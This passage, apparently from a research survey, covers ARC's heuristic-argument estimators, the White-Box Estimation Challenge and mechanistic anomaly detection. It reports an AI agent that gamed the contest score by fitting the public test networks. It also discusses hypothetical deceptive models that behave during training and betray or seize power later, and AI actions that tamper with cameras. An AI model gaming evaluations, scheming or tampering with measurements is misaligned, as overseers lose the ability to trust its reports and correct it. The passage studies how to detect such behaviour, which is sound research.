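Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two calculations that always agree on the test data. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* considers a program that checks whether $1/x_0<1/x_1$, and the hypothesis that the program checks whether $x_0>x_1$. For whole numbers from 1 to 9, the two conditions are equivalent, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. But for $x_0=-1$ and $x_1=2$, the first condition is true and the second is false.

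### Circuit scores depend on how the rest is switched off

A circuit is a set of a network's components and connections that supposedly does a particular task. To score one, researchers switch off everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Automated methods search for small circuits with high scores. One such method, ACDC, tests the network's connections and removes those that make little difference. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, a co-author said that follow-up work would choose connections by gradient descent.

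Researchers can switch off a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on a random input. Suppose a component outputs $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the next step squares that number, so the result is always 1. Using the value from a random input leaves the result at 1, so the component seems to carry no information that matters. But using zero or the average, which is also zero here, changes the result to 0, so the component seems essential.

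In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that published scoring methods were highly sensitive to apparently minor choices of this kind, and concluded that a circuit's score partly reflects the researchers' method. Redwood prefers values from random inputs to zeros or averages, because those can put a network into states it never normally reaches.

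A circuit can also score well without being as small as possible. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the full model.

A heuristic estimator similarly needs a rule for handling whatever an argument leaves out. Sparse covariance propagation treats unlisted covariances as zero, while another estimator might fill them in with the highest-entropy guess. A search could find different lists of covariances for the same network, depending on which estimator is used.

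### Checks that catch some false explanations

The simplest control is to run the search again on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so a high score must come from the search or the test. ARC could use this control too. Its estimator for wide random MLPs is already accurate without an argument, so if an argument-finder appeared to explain a great deal about an untrained network, the score would probably be wrong.

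This control might not expose the false carry variable, because that explanation combines two directions that exist in the trained model. The removal experiment was a better check in this case because it tests whether the model needs the supposed variable, while the swap test only tests whether changing the variable can control the output.

Penalizing an argument's complexity, as surprise accounting does, would help with the flexible maps. The eight-layer map matched the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training, while a four-layer map's score dipped early, at step 1,000. Later, one or two layers were enough, and by the end a rotation came close. This suggests that training had made the variable easier to read, which the eight-layer map's near-perfect scores didn't show.

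*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives no principled way to decide how much added complexity a given improvement in the score justifies. Researchers debated the same question about probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's hidden states, without resolving it. A penalty for complexity would also have little effect on the false carry variable, because the extra linear map on two coordinates contains only four numbers.

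Testing on new questions can be misleading if they share details with the training questions. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences differed from the training sentences but used the same people's names. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. The same problem could arise with the matching sampling principle, which tests an argument on random contexts. If every context comes from one distribution, a good average score may depend on details that don't hold elsewhere.

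Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, now recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements meant to show whether its actions turned out well. This avoids having to define a faithful explanation, but a search could still overfit to the chosen task.

### Measuring a network and deducing its behaviour

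These tests all run the network on sampled inputs and measure its output, whereas a heuristic estimator is supposed to deduce an average from the network's structure. This difference makes the non-linear result less directly worrying for ARC. The flexible map could carry out the algorithm's computation itself because the swap test puts the map's output back into the network. An argument for sparse covariance propagation can't do this, because it only lists pairs, and the estimator calculates their covariances. The risk is greater if an estimator accepts statements it can't check, because an argument could then state the answer, such as an average of 0.0173, much like a map that has already done the computation.

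The reward also differs, because DAS rewards a search for confirming an algorithm chosen in advance. This is more like rewarding an argument-finder for a low estimate of failure than for an accurate one. The false alignments are therefore strong evidence against rewarding a search for reaching a preferred conclusion, but weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which rewards accuracy whether the estimate is high or low.

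Like random sampling, sampled tests also tend to miss rare failures. Even with good controls, an explanation could get a perfect score on such a test without covering the behaviour that ARC most wants to predict.

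## Comparing the estimates with random sampling

Random sampling is the natural benchmark for a heuristic estimator because it works on any network and its error is easy to calculate, although it misses rare failures. If an estimator is less accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, analysing the network's structure was not worthwhile.

### Three events, each one in a million

ARC gives the example of a detector with three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being met. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate their separate probabilities from about three million runs and multiply them to get the chance that all three are met. Estimating that chance by direct sampling takes about $10^{18}$ runs.

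Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. In a million runs, each condition holds once on average, but there is a 37% chance that a given condition never holds, which would make the estimated product zero. With 100 million runs for each of the three conditions, the error is about 10% for each probability and about 17% for their product. Direct sampling would need about $3\times10^{19}$ runs for the same accuracy, a hundred billion times the 300 million used to estimate the conditions separately.

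This saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. The samples can't establish that, so the evidence has to come from the network's structure. Suppose the second condition holds in one out of every thousand cases where the first does. The true probability is then $10^{-15}$, a thousand times the estimate of $10^{-18}$. But the first two conditions would occur together only once in a billion runs, so 300 million runs would probably contain no such case.

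The example also shows that researchers can check an estimate against sampling only where sampling works, so they have to test their estimators on events much more common than the ones they care about most.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

In an early test in 2024, a cleverer form of sampling did best. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton took language models with one, two and four layers and compared methods for estimating how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once under plain sampling. Wu and Hilton used about four billion runs to find the true probabilities.

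Two of the methods extrapolated from the model's activations. One split each final activation vector into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. Any first part could then be paired with any second part, so 65,000 runs gave about four billion combinations. The other method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

The competing methods used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, draws them more often, and reduces their weight to compensate. If one kind of input is drawn 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each draw counts one thousandth as much.

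In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling beat extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, and if those inputs are very hard to find, the estimate will stay close to zero. Extrapolation doesn't need such inputs. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods still started from sampled activations, whereas ARC's later method for random networks starts from the weights.

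### Random networks, without running them

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reports that cumulant propagation clearly outperformed sampling. ARC's researchers tested it on random ReLU networks 4 to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied the highest order of cumulant, $K$, from 1 to 4. They used about 17 billion runs per network to find the true averages, and divided each squared error by the variance of a single run. In these units, sampling with $N$ runs has an expected error of exactly $1/N$. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning individual additions and multiplications.

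At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same amount of compute. With four hidden layers, the advantage was usually a factor of 10 to 100, and with eight, the method did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points evenly instead of drawing them independently, was at most about ten times better than plain sampling.

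The researchers also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width $n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the result holds on average over random weights.

Their conjecture about depth helps explain where the advantage ends. With $L$ hidden layers, they expect an error of at most about $(L/n)^K$, ignoring constant factors. The basic algorithm takes about $Ln^{K+1}$ steps, and one run of the network takes about $Ln^2$. Sampling could therefore use the same computation for $n^{K-1}$ runs, with an error of $1/n^{K-1}$. The ratio of the two errors is

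$$\frac{(L/n)^K}{1/n^{K-1}}=\frac{L^K}{n},$$

and the mechanistic estimate wins when this is below 1. For $n=256$ and $K=3$, the ratio is 0.25 with four hidden layers, 2 with eight and 128 with 32. These figures are rough, and a more compact way of storing the cumulants improves on them, but they show why greater depth hurts most when $K$ is high.

The FLOP counts also make the method look somewhat more efficient than it was in practice, because they leave out repeated work that better software would avoid. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling.

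To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, set $K=3$, and compared the estimates with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 runs. Sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability drops below about one in 5,700. At one in 570,000, the typical relative error is about 1,000% for sampling and 100% for guessing zero, while the mechanistic estimate's error was under 30%. The mechanistic estimate was more accurate than every other method tested down to a probability of about one in 57 million.

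The matching sampling principle's condition doesn't penalise an estimator for always returning 0 when failures are very rare, but relative error does.

### A contest to beat sampling

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited anyone to write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average output on Gaussian inputs. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

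AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, ran a warm-up round and two prize rounds. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the settings:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| FLOPs allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
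| Prize money | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* explains that the score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by 0.1 if that share is smaller. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, its prediction for that network is set to all zeros.

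Under this formula, the number of samples barely affects the score. Doubling the runs halves the error but doubles the share of the budget used, so the score stays the same. Entrants who sampled could improve their scores only by making each run use less of the budget or provide more information. The formula also does little to reward methods for using very little of the budget. In the warm-up, covariance propagation had an error of 37 millionths and used only 0.6% of the budget, but its score was the same as if it had used 10%.

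### Why sampling did well in Phase 1

According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. Plain sampling scores about 0.62 millionths on these networks. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026), an entrant with the username skibidi toilet reports scoring about 0.11 millionths.

That entry relies on the networks having no bias terms, which means that doubling an input doubles every activation. The average length of an input is known exactly, so only its direction needs sampling. The program uses 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites, for a total of 66,048. Averaging over them gives the exact answer for any polynomial of degree five or less. Such polynomials account for only about 36% of the variance, but covering degree six as well would take 43 times as many directions.

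The program also runs 1,344 of the directions first to find neurons that rarely become active, then skips those neurons for the remaining directions. With this and faster matrix multiplication, it used 41% of the budget.

The public leaderboard does not give the final standings, because AIcrowd awards prizes after running the programs on networks entrants have never seen. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes the public board when Phase 1 closed in August. AIcrowd had removed the top two entries, whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. Three of the best documented entries scored between about 0.086 and 0.097 millionths, and all used versions of the same set of directions.

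Less is known about the methods behind many other entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. For $K=2$, the rough ratio $L^K/n$ drops from 4 to 0.25. An entrant's measurements in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* show the same trend. They give the error of a sampling-free method divided by that of comparable plain sampling, so the method wins where the figure is below 1:

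| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

On the Phase 1 networks (width 256, 32 layers), the sampling-free method has almost exactly the same error as plain sampling. On the Phase 2 networks (width 1,024, 16 layers), its error is about an eighth of plain sampling's.

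While Phase 2 was still open, a cumulant-propagation entry with $K=3$ stood around tenth on the public board. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, gives its error as 0.021 millionths and its score as 0.0054. An earlier entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined covariance propagation, weighted 0.75, with sampling, weighted 0.25. If the two errors are unrelated and sampling's squared error is three times that of covariance propagation, those weights are optimal and give a squared error a quarter lower than covariance propagation alone. The reported improvement over the entry's baseline was 24.85%.

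### One entrant, two methods

Some entrants tried both mechanistic estimation and sampling on the same networks. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) reports a graded error of 5.9 millionths for a mechanistic entry in Phase 1. Henry expects about 7.4 millionths in a typical run. Henry's sampling entry had an error of about 1.6 millionths. Neither entry used the whole budget, and the sampling entry also had the better score.

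The mechanistic entry started from covariance propagation, which has an error of about 60 millionths on these networks. Henry first checked whether the Gaussian approximation was too crude. When given the true means and covariances going into the last layer, the approximation had an error of only 1.2 millionths, so most of the error had built up over the earlier layers.

However, when Henry corrected each layer separately by replacing its estimated covariances with the true ones, the final error rose from 60 to 100 millionths. The covariance errors had been partly cancelling errors in the means. Henry therefore fitted 512 correction coefficients to the estimator's own running state, so that each correction accounted for earlier errors.

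A search that rewards only final accuracy may reject a correct statement about one layer because it makes the estimate worse, and keep two errors that happen to cancel. The cancellation seems fairly regular on random networks, which is why Henry's coefficients also worked on new networks, but training could change how the errors cancel.

Henry's mechanistic entry also used sampling. It ran each network on 4,096 random inputs to measure how far the activations departed from a Gaussian distribution. Noise in those measurements caused about half of its remaining error.

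Cipo's team had a similar result. According to Henry (username jamesrahenry), the team's mechanistic entry had an error of 2.7 millionths and its sampling entry had an error of 0.19 millionths. The team borrowed from the mechanistic approach in its sampling entry, using an analytic estimate of the ninth layer to correct the sampled averages at the end. This reduced the sampling entry's error by about 18%.

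### Accuracy doesn't show that a method is mechanistic

The contest was designed to reward accurate averages computed with little compute, and it did. But ARC wants mechanistic estimates because they might reveal failures that never appear in a sample, and the score doesn't measure that. The 66,048 directions work well for averages but would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 57 million inputs. A contest on rare events would more directly test whether estimates can reveal such failures, although importance sampling might win it, as it did in 2024.

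It is also hard to write a rule that excludes sampling. ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method is whether it avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. The program's 66,048 directions come from an algebraic construction, and only their overall orientation is random, but the program still runs the network on examples and treats them as representative of all other inputs.

ARC had hoped to avoid the problem by finding a purely formal test. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. The test is whether the squared errors at all budgets $N$ add up to a finite number. For sampling, the sum is proportional to $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$, which grows without limit. A squared error that shrinks only slightly faster, such as $1/(N\log^2N)$, gives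 a finite total.

If the conjecture had been true, ARC could have asked AI systems to search for estimators that pass this test, without defining "mechanistic". The researchers found estimators that pass it for several problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. But just before they published, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture, and ARC verified the counterexample in Lean. It does not refute the matching sampling principle.

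Another flaw in the test is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often pass it, although they are not mechanistic. Proving the conjecture would not have fixed this. Hilton and colleagues still sometimes give the test to AI systems as a rough guide, but they no longer prioritize this line of research. They now call the roughly one person-year spent on it a strategic mistake, partly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving the formal problem.

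In the contest, people make the judgement instead. A fifth of the prize money in each phase goes to the best algorithmic contribution, which AIcrowd describes as the entry that most advances ARC's work on mechanistic estimation. The judges consider the written explanation as well as the score.

### Searching for estimators instead of arguments

AI did much of the searching in the contest, with ARC's encouragement. Claude proposed experiments and wrote the code for Henry's mechanistic entry, while Henry directed the work and reviewed the results. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author.

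This kind of search can exploit flaws in a score. Another entrant, who left almost all the research to AI agents, found that one of them had improved its score by fitting the estimator to the public test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an entrant pointed to a submission that used the same number of FLOPs on every private network but different numbers on different public ones, which suggests that its code treated the public networks differently. ARC had also warned that programs could tamper with the software that counts FLOPs.

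The contest is only indirect evidence about the hybrid design, because entrants searched for whole estimators. They could change the rule that produces the estimate, and many chose to sample. The hybrid design fixes that rule, so if the rule never treats sampled runs as representative of the rest, no argument can turn it into a sampling method. People therefore settle whether the method is mechanistic before the search begins, and scoring doesn't have to test for it.

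Some entries differed even more from the hybrid design. Pepper's estimator avoids sampling, but it carries the estimate from layer to layer with a rule partly learned by gradient descent.

The contest networks were also random, not trained. A direct test of the hybrid design would use trained networks, fix the estimator, and let entrants submit only arguments. ARC doesn't yet have an estimator that can match sampling on trained networks in general, even when given a good argument.

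## Using found arguments to detect anomalies

A heuristic estimator predicts how often a model does something over many inputs. People who deploy the model also have to judge single outputs, and one that looks fine may still result from something going wrong. ARC proposes catching these cases with mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output that looks normal but came about for a different reason than usual. For this, an argument has to distinguish the usual reason from other possible ones, which it can fail to do even if it predicts averages accurately.

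### A diamond in a vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022. Cameras film a diamond in a vault. An AI proposes ways to protect the diamond, and a model predicts what the cameras will show after each one. People want to choose an action after which the diamond is still visible. But the predicted images can look the same whether the diamond is still there or someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place.

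To predict a steady image of a diamond, the model has to make millions of pixels consistent over time and across several angles. Something in its computation must account for this consistency. In a model that simulates physics, the pixels might be consistent because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same, but this explanation no longer applies.

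Mechanistic anomaly detection looks at how the model handles an input, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or products, as when a factory rejects parts with odd measurements. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC gave the example of a model that has learned to add. Numbers larger than any it has seen shouldn't raise an alarm if the model adds them in the same way.

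Christiano hopes the same method would expose a deceptive model. Suppose a model predicts honestly during training because it expects developers to replace it otherwise, and starts giving false answers once it can get away with it. During training, its answers vary only with its beliefs, because it always decides to be honest. Later, its answers also vary with its strategy, and this added dependence would be a new mechanism even if the same parts of the network carry it out.

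### From trusted cases to a flag

ARC's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond looks safe, and make sure that tampering explains at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of them.
2. Search for an argument $\pi$ that accounts for how often the diamond looks safe in these cases.
3. Consider every part of $\pi$ that keeps some mechanisms, drops others, and still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour.
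4. For a new case, find the part from step 3 that accounts for the least of what happened. If it accounts for very little, raise an alarm.

The third step is needed because nobody knows which mechanisms in $\pi$ are bad. If the bad ones together account for at most $\varepsilon$, at least one of the remaining parts contains none of them.

Suppose $\pi$ contains three separate mechanisms. In 90% of trusted cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 9.99% a lock stops the robber, and in 0.01% someone tampers with the cameras. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, a part of $\pi$ can pass step 3 without the tampering mechanism, but not without either of the other two. A part without tampering doesn't explain a new case that depends on it, so the detector flags that case. It doesn't flag a case in which the lock holds, because every part that passes step 3 includes the lock.

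### What a learned finder can do to each step

The finder learns what is normal from the trusted cases alone. The trusted data in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) contains no labelled examples of tampering, because the labels would have to come from some further measurement, such as human judgement, and the researchers wanted methods that work even when that measurement can be fooled too. The finder therefore gets no labelled example of what it should keep separate. If tampering gets into 0.2% of the trusted cases while $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, an argument that leaves tampering out explains only 99.8% of the behaviour, which is less than the required 99.9%. The argument then has to include tampering, and the detector never flags it.

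Even with perfectly clean data, a good argument $\pi$ may include tampering, because the model can represent it and gives it some probability. Checking only whether $\pi$ accounts for a new case would then not flag tampering. The third step solves this only if $\pi$ lists tampering as a separate mechanism. $\pi$ could instead contain the single claim that something in front of the camera reflects light as a diamond does. That claim covers both the diamond and the fake, so there is no separate tampering mechanism to drop. Rewarding the finder for short arguments, as in surprise accounting, encourages this kind of merging.

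The opposite mistake is to divide the behaviour too finely. Suppose the finder describes 1,000 kinds of ordinary safety, each responsible for 0.1% of the trusted cases. The detector can drop any one kind and still explain the required 99.9% of trusted cases, so it flags every ordinary case. The Alignment Research Center gives an example with a billion mechanisms and considers the problem manageable. It proposes either making $\varepsilon$ smaller or having the AI produce plans that look safe for the same mix of reasons as the trusted cases. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more confidence that the trusted cases are clean.

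These arguments could all give the same estimate of how often the diamond looks safe. A score based on accuracy, such as the one in the matching sampling principle, therefore wouldn't help the finder divide the behaviour, even though the division determines what gets flagged.

The last step is also a search, and a poor search can make the detector miss tampering. If it misses the part of $\pi$ that explains a new case least, it will overstate how much of the case is normal. In a neural-network verifier, by contrast, the bound is loose but still true when gradient descent tunes the slopes poorly. The search over $\pi$ also needs limits on what it can drop. ARC wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum. If the search could drop any individual case, it could always drop the new one, and every case would look suspicious.

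### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a fairly accurate detector can be hard to use when tampering is rare. Suppose tampering occurs in one case out of 100,000, and a detector catches it every time but also flags 1% of honest cases. In 100,000 cases, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and one true alarm. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, checking them all takes about 167 hours. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

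The harm from false alarms depends on what people do with the alarms. If an AI proposes 1,000 honest plans and the detector rejects ten of them, little is lost. But if alarms shut down a running system, 1,000 false ones could make the system useless.

In the interview, Xu argued that a detector can keep false alarms rare when new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a mechanism never appears in a million trusted cases, it probably doesn't occur much more often than once in a million. The detector could then flag every mechanism absent from the trusted cases and still have a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

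That works for one rare mechanism but not necessarily for many. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless mechanisms, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. About 37% of them will be missing from a million trusted cases, so roughly one new case in 2,700 will use a mechanism absent from those cases. The false-alarm rate is then about 370 times Xu's figure.

### New defences and old cameras

In deployment, new cases usually differ from the trusted ones. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted cases, the detector may treat a clever new defence as being as suspicious as tampering. Xu describes the goal as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason, but be in the vault for any reason. In Filan's example, a devil will take the diamond unless the AI wins a game of chess. Winning at chess is a new way to protect the diamond, but the camera still shows the diamond because it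 is there.

ARC's idea for separating the two uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half the trusted cases, and each sensor also reports a diamond by mistake in one of every thousand cases without one. Each sensor then reports a diamond about half the time. If the reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in about a quarter of cases, but they do so in about half. To account for this, the argument has to include the diamond as a common cause, but it can leave out the coincidence of two mistakes, which produces only about one in a million of the joint reports.

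If someone tampers with both sensors, the remaining argument can explain each reading separately but not the two together, so the detector raises an alarm. If the AI wins its chess game, the diamond still causes both readings, so there is no alarm. This only works if the estimator can use the explanation for each sensor reporting a diamond without also predicting that both do. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. Cumulant propagation might allow it, since an argument there can include each sensor's mean and leave out a contribution to their covariance. In 2022 ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about what its arguments would look like.

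### Primes and their imitators

All of this assumes that some fast algorithm can tell the two mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses tests for prime numbers to show how this assumption might fail.

The Fermat test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$, and $n$ passes if dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. But a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561=3\times11\times17$.

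A number $n$ passes for every $a$ when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime factor $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number $561 = 3 \cdot 11 \cdot 17$ meets it through three coincidences, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Primes and 561 therefore pass the test for different reasons.

Carmichael numbers are rare, with only 43 below one million compared with 78,498 primes, but a search can easily end up with one. If someone asks for a multiple of 17 above 17 that always passes the test, no prime qualifies, so the search can return only Carmichael numbers such as 561. Similarly, if really protecting the diamond is hard enough, a search for an action that keeps it on camera could end up with tampering.

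Mathematicians have fast tests that distinguish primes from composites such as 561. When $n$ is an odd prime, the only numbers below $n$ whose squares leave remainder 1 on division by $n$ are 1 and $n-1$. But $67^2=4{,}489=8\times561+1$, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test finds such numbers by checking intermediate powers. Starting from 2, it finds that $2^{280}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 561 and that $2^{140}$ leaves 67.

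People knew the Fermat test long before they found these stronger tests in the 1970s, and ARC knows of no automatic way to derive the stronger tests from it. An argument-finder might likewise learn why outputs look good without learning how to tell the good ones from the imitations. The stronger tests are also more complicated than the Fermat test, so learning one could be harder than learning the original behaviour.

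ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known fast algorithm can distinguish. But in its post, ARC estimated about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. If they aren't, a better argument-finder won't help, and interpretability or training a model to report tampering honestly would have the same problem. A fallback would be to make the sensors so hard to tamper with that protecting the diamond is easier than tampering with them.

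### Objections and replies

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI fights them off with a swarm of its own, using physics that was not involved in any trusted case. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected them only in stranger situations, but nobody could settle the disagreement without an algorithm to test.

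ARC often studied an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. The detector has to flag when a faster model would give a different answer, without running the slow model. Matolcsi thinks this is still too hard. If the slow model searches every possible continuation of a chess game and the fast model is a neural network, they may usually choose the same move, but their internal steps share almost nothing that an argument could match up.

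Another proposal relies on half-finished tampering being easy to see. If an AI has faked two cameras and someone removes half its actions from the prediction, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty stand. Removing half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi objects that the AI could hire people to do all the tampering, leaving no half-finished version to find. And if the robber also attacks the cameras, removing half of an honest defence leaves some cameras unprotected, so the detector would flag an innocent AI. ARC acknowledged the second weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi described it in 2025.

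Matolcsi also points out that a scheming model may always act for the same reason. If it does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run, that explains both its good behaviour during tests and its eventual betrayal. Xu had answered a similar worry from Filan about a model that plans to behave until day 50. If training ends on day 40, any argument that explains the model's good behaviour has to include the fact that the model's date check always passed. On day 50 the check fails, and the detector raises an alarm before anyone knows what the model will do.

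For the scheming model, the corresponding fact is that betrayal was not advantageous in any trusted case. This seems a good answer if the finder records that fact instead of using a general rule about power that covers both outcomes. But treating constants this way also causes false alarms. As Xu noted, a model trained only on dates before 2024 would trigger one the first time it processed a date from 2024.

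An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi counted false alarms among the most serious objections, but said Christiano still expected to overcome them. In 2026, another ARC researcher listed anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. Nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and this researcher could not "even begin to articulate" how it would work. Many colleagues remained optimistic about the idea, but ARC had mostly postponed work on it.

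In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains the delay by saying that finding arguments at all will probably be the main bottleneck. In the discussion of that post, he describes a use for such arguments that doesn't require defining "normal". Developers could use the estimator to judge how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. It wouldn't jump if the model could also fool the investigators, so the problem of the tampered camera remains.

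### Detectors that use learned features

Researchers have tested simpler detectors on models with planted faults. These are stand-ins for ARC's proposal, because none of them uses a heuristic argument. Most record a model's internal features on trusted examples and flag new cases whose features look different. They don't derive the model's behaviour from its structure, so they can't determine whether a new case needs an additional mechanism.

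In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in two ways. Each model was trained to answer as well as it could when a prompt contained one of 16 names in Alice's group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names in Bob's group. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to pick out prompts from Bob's group among hard questions with new names.

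The results are AUROC scores. An AUROC score is the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
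| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | not learned | not learned | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | not learned | not learned |
| Textual inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | not learned | not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | not learned | not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

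"Not learned" means the model never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little or no faulty behaviour to detect. On city populations and sentiment, Llama did learn the difference, but the average detector did no better than guessing. The "best" columns are optimistic, because picking the best detector for a task requires knowing which cases are anomalous.

Some of the success probably had little to do with the faulty rule. On modular addition, the detectors averaged 0.88 on Mistral even though the model barely behaved differently for the two groups, so they were presumably reacting to something else in the prompts. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. Over 99% of the easy science questions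 had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even normal answers looked new to the detectors.

Combining detectors can greatly reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. If two such detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 1%, requiring both to raise an alarm would cut 1,000 false alarms to 10. But the performance of detectors that used activations in different ways was highly correlated, at 0.97 to 0.99. Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much changing each part of the network would alter the answer, were less closely related to them, with a correlation of 0.60. Even so, simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better methods and tests.

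*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that does much better on planted triggers. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and measures, after each one, how improbable the model's original output has become and how well the model does on trusted examples. If the output and the examples depend on the same internal mechanisms, these measurements should rise and fall together, so the method raises an alarm when their correlation is low.

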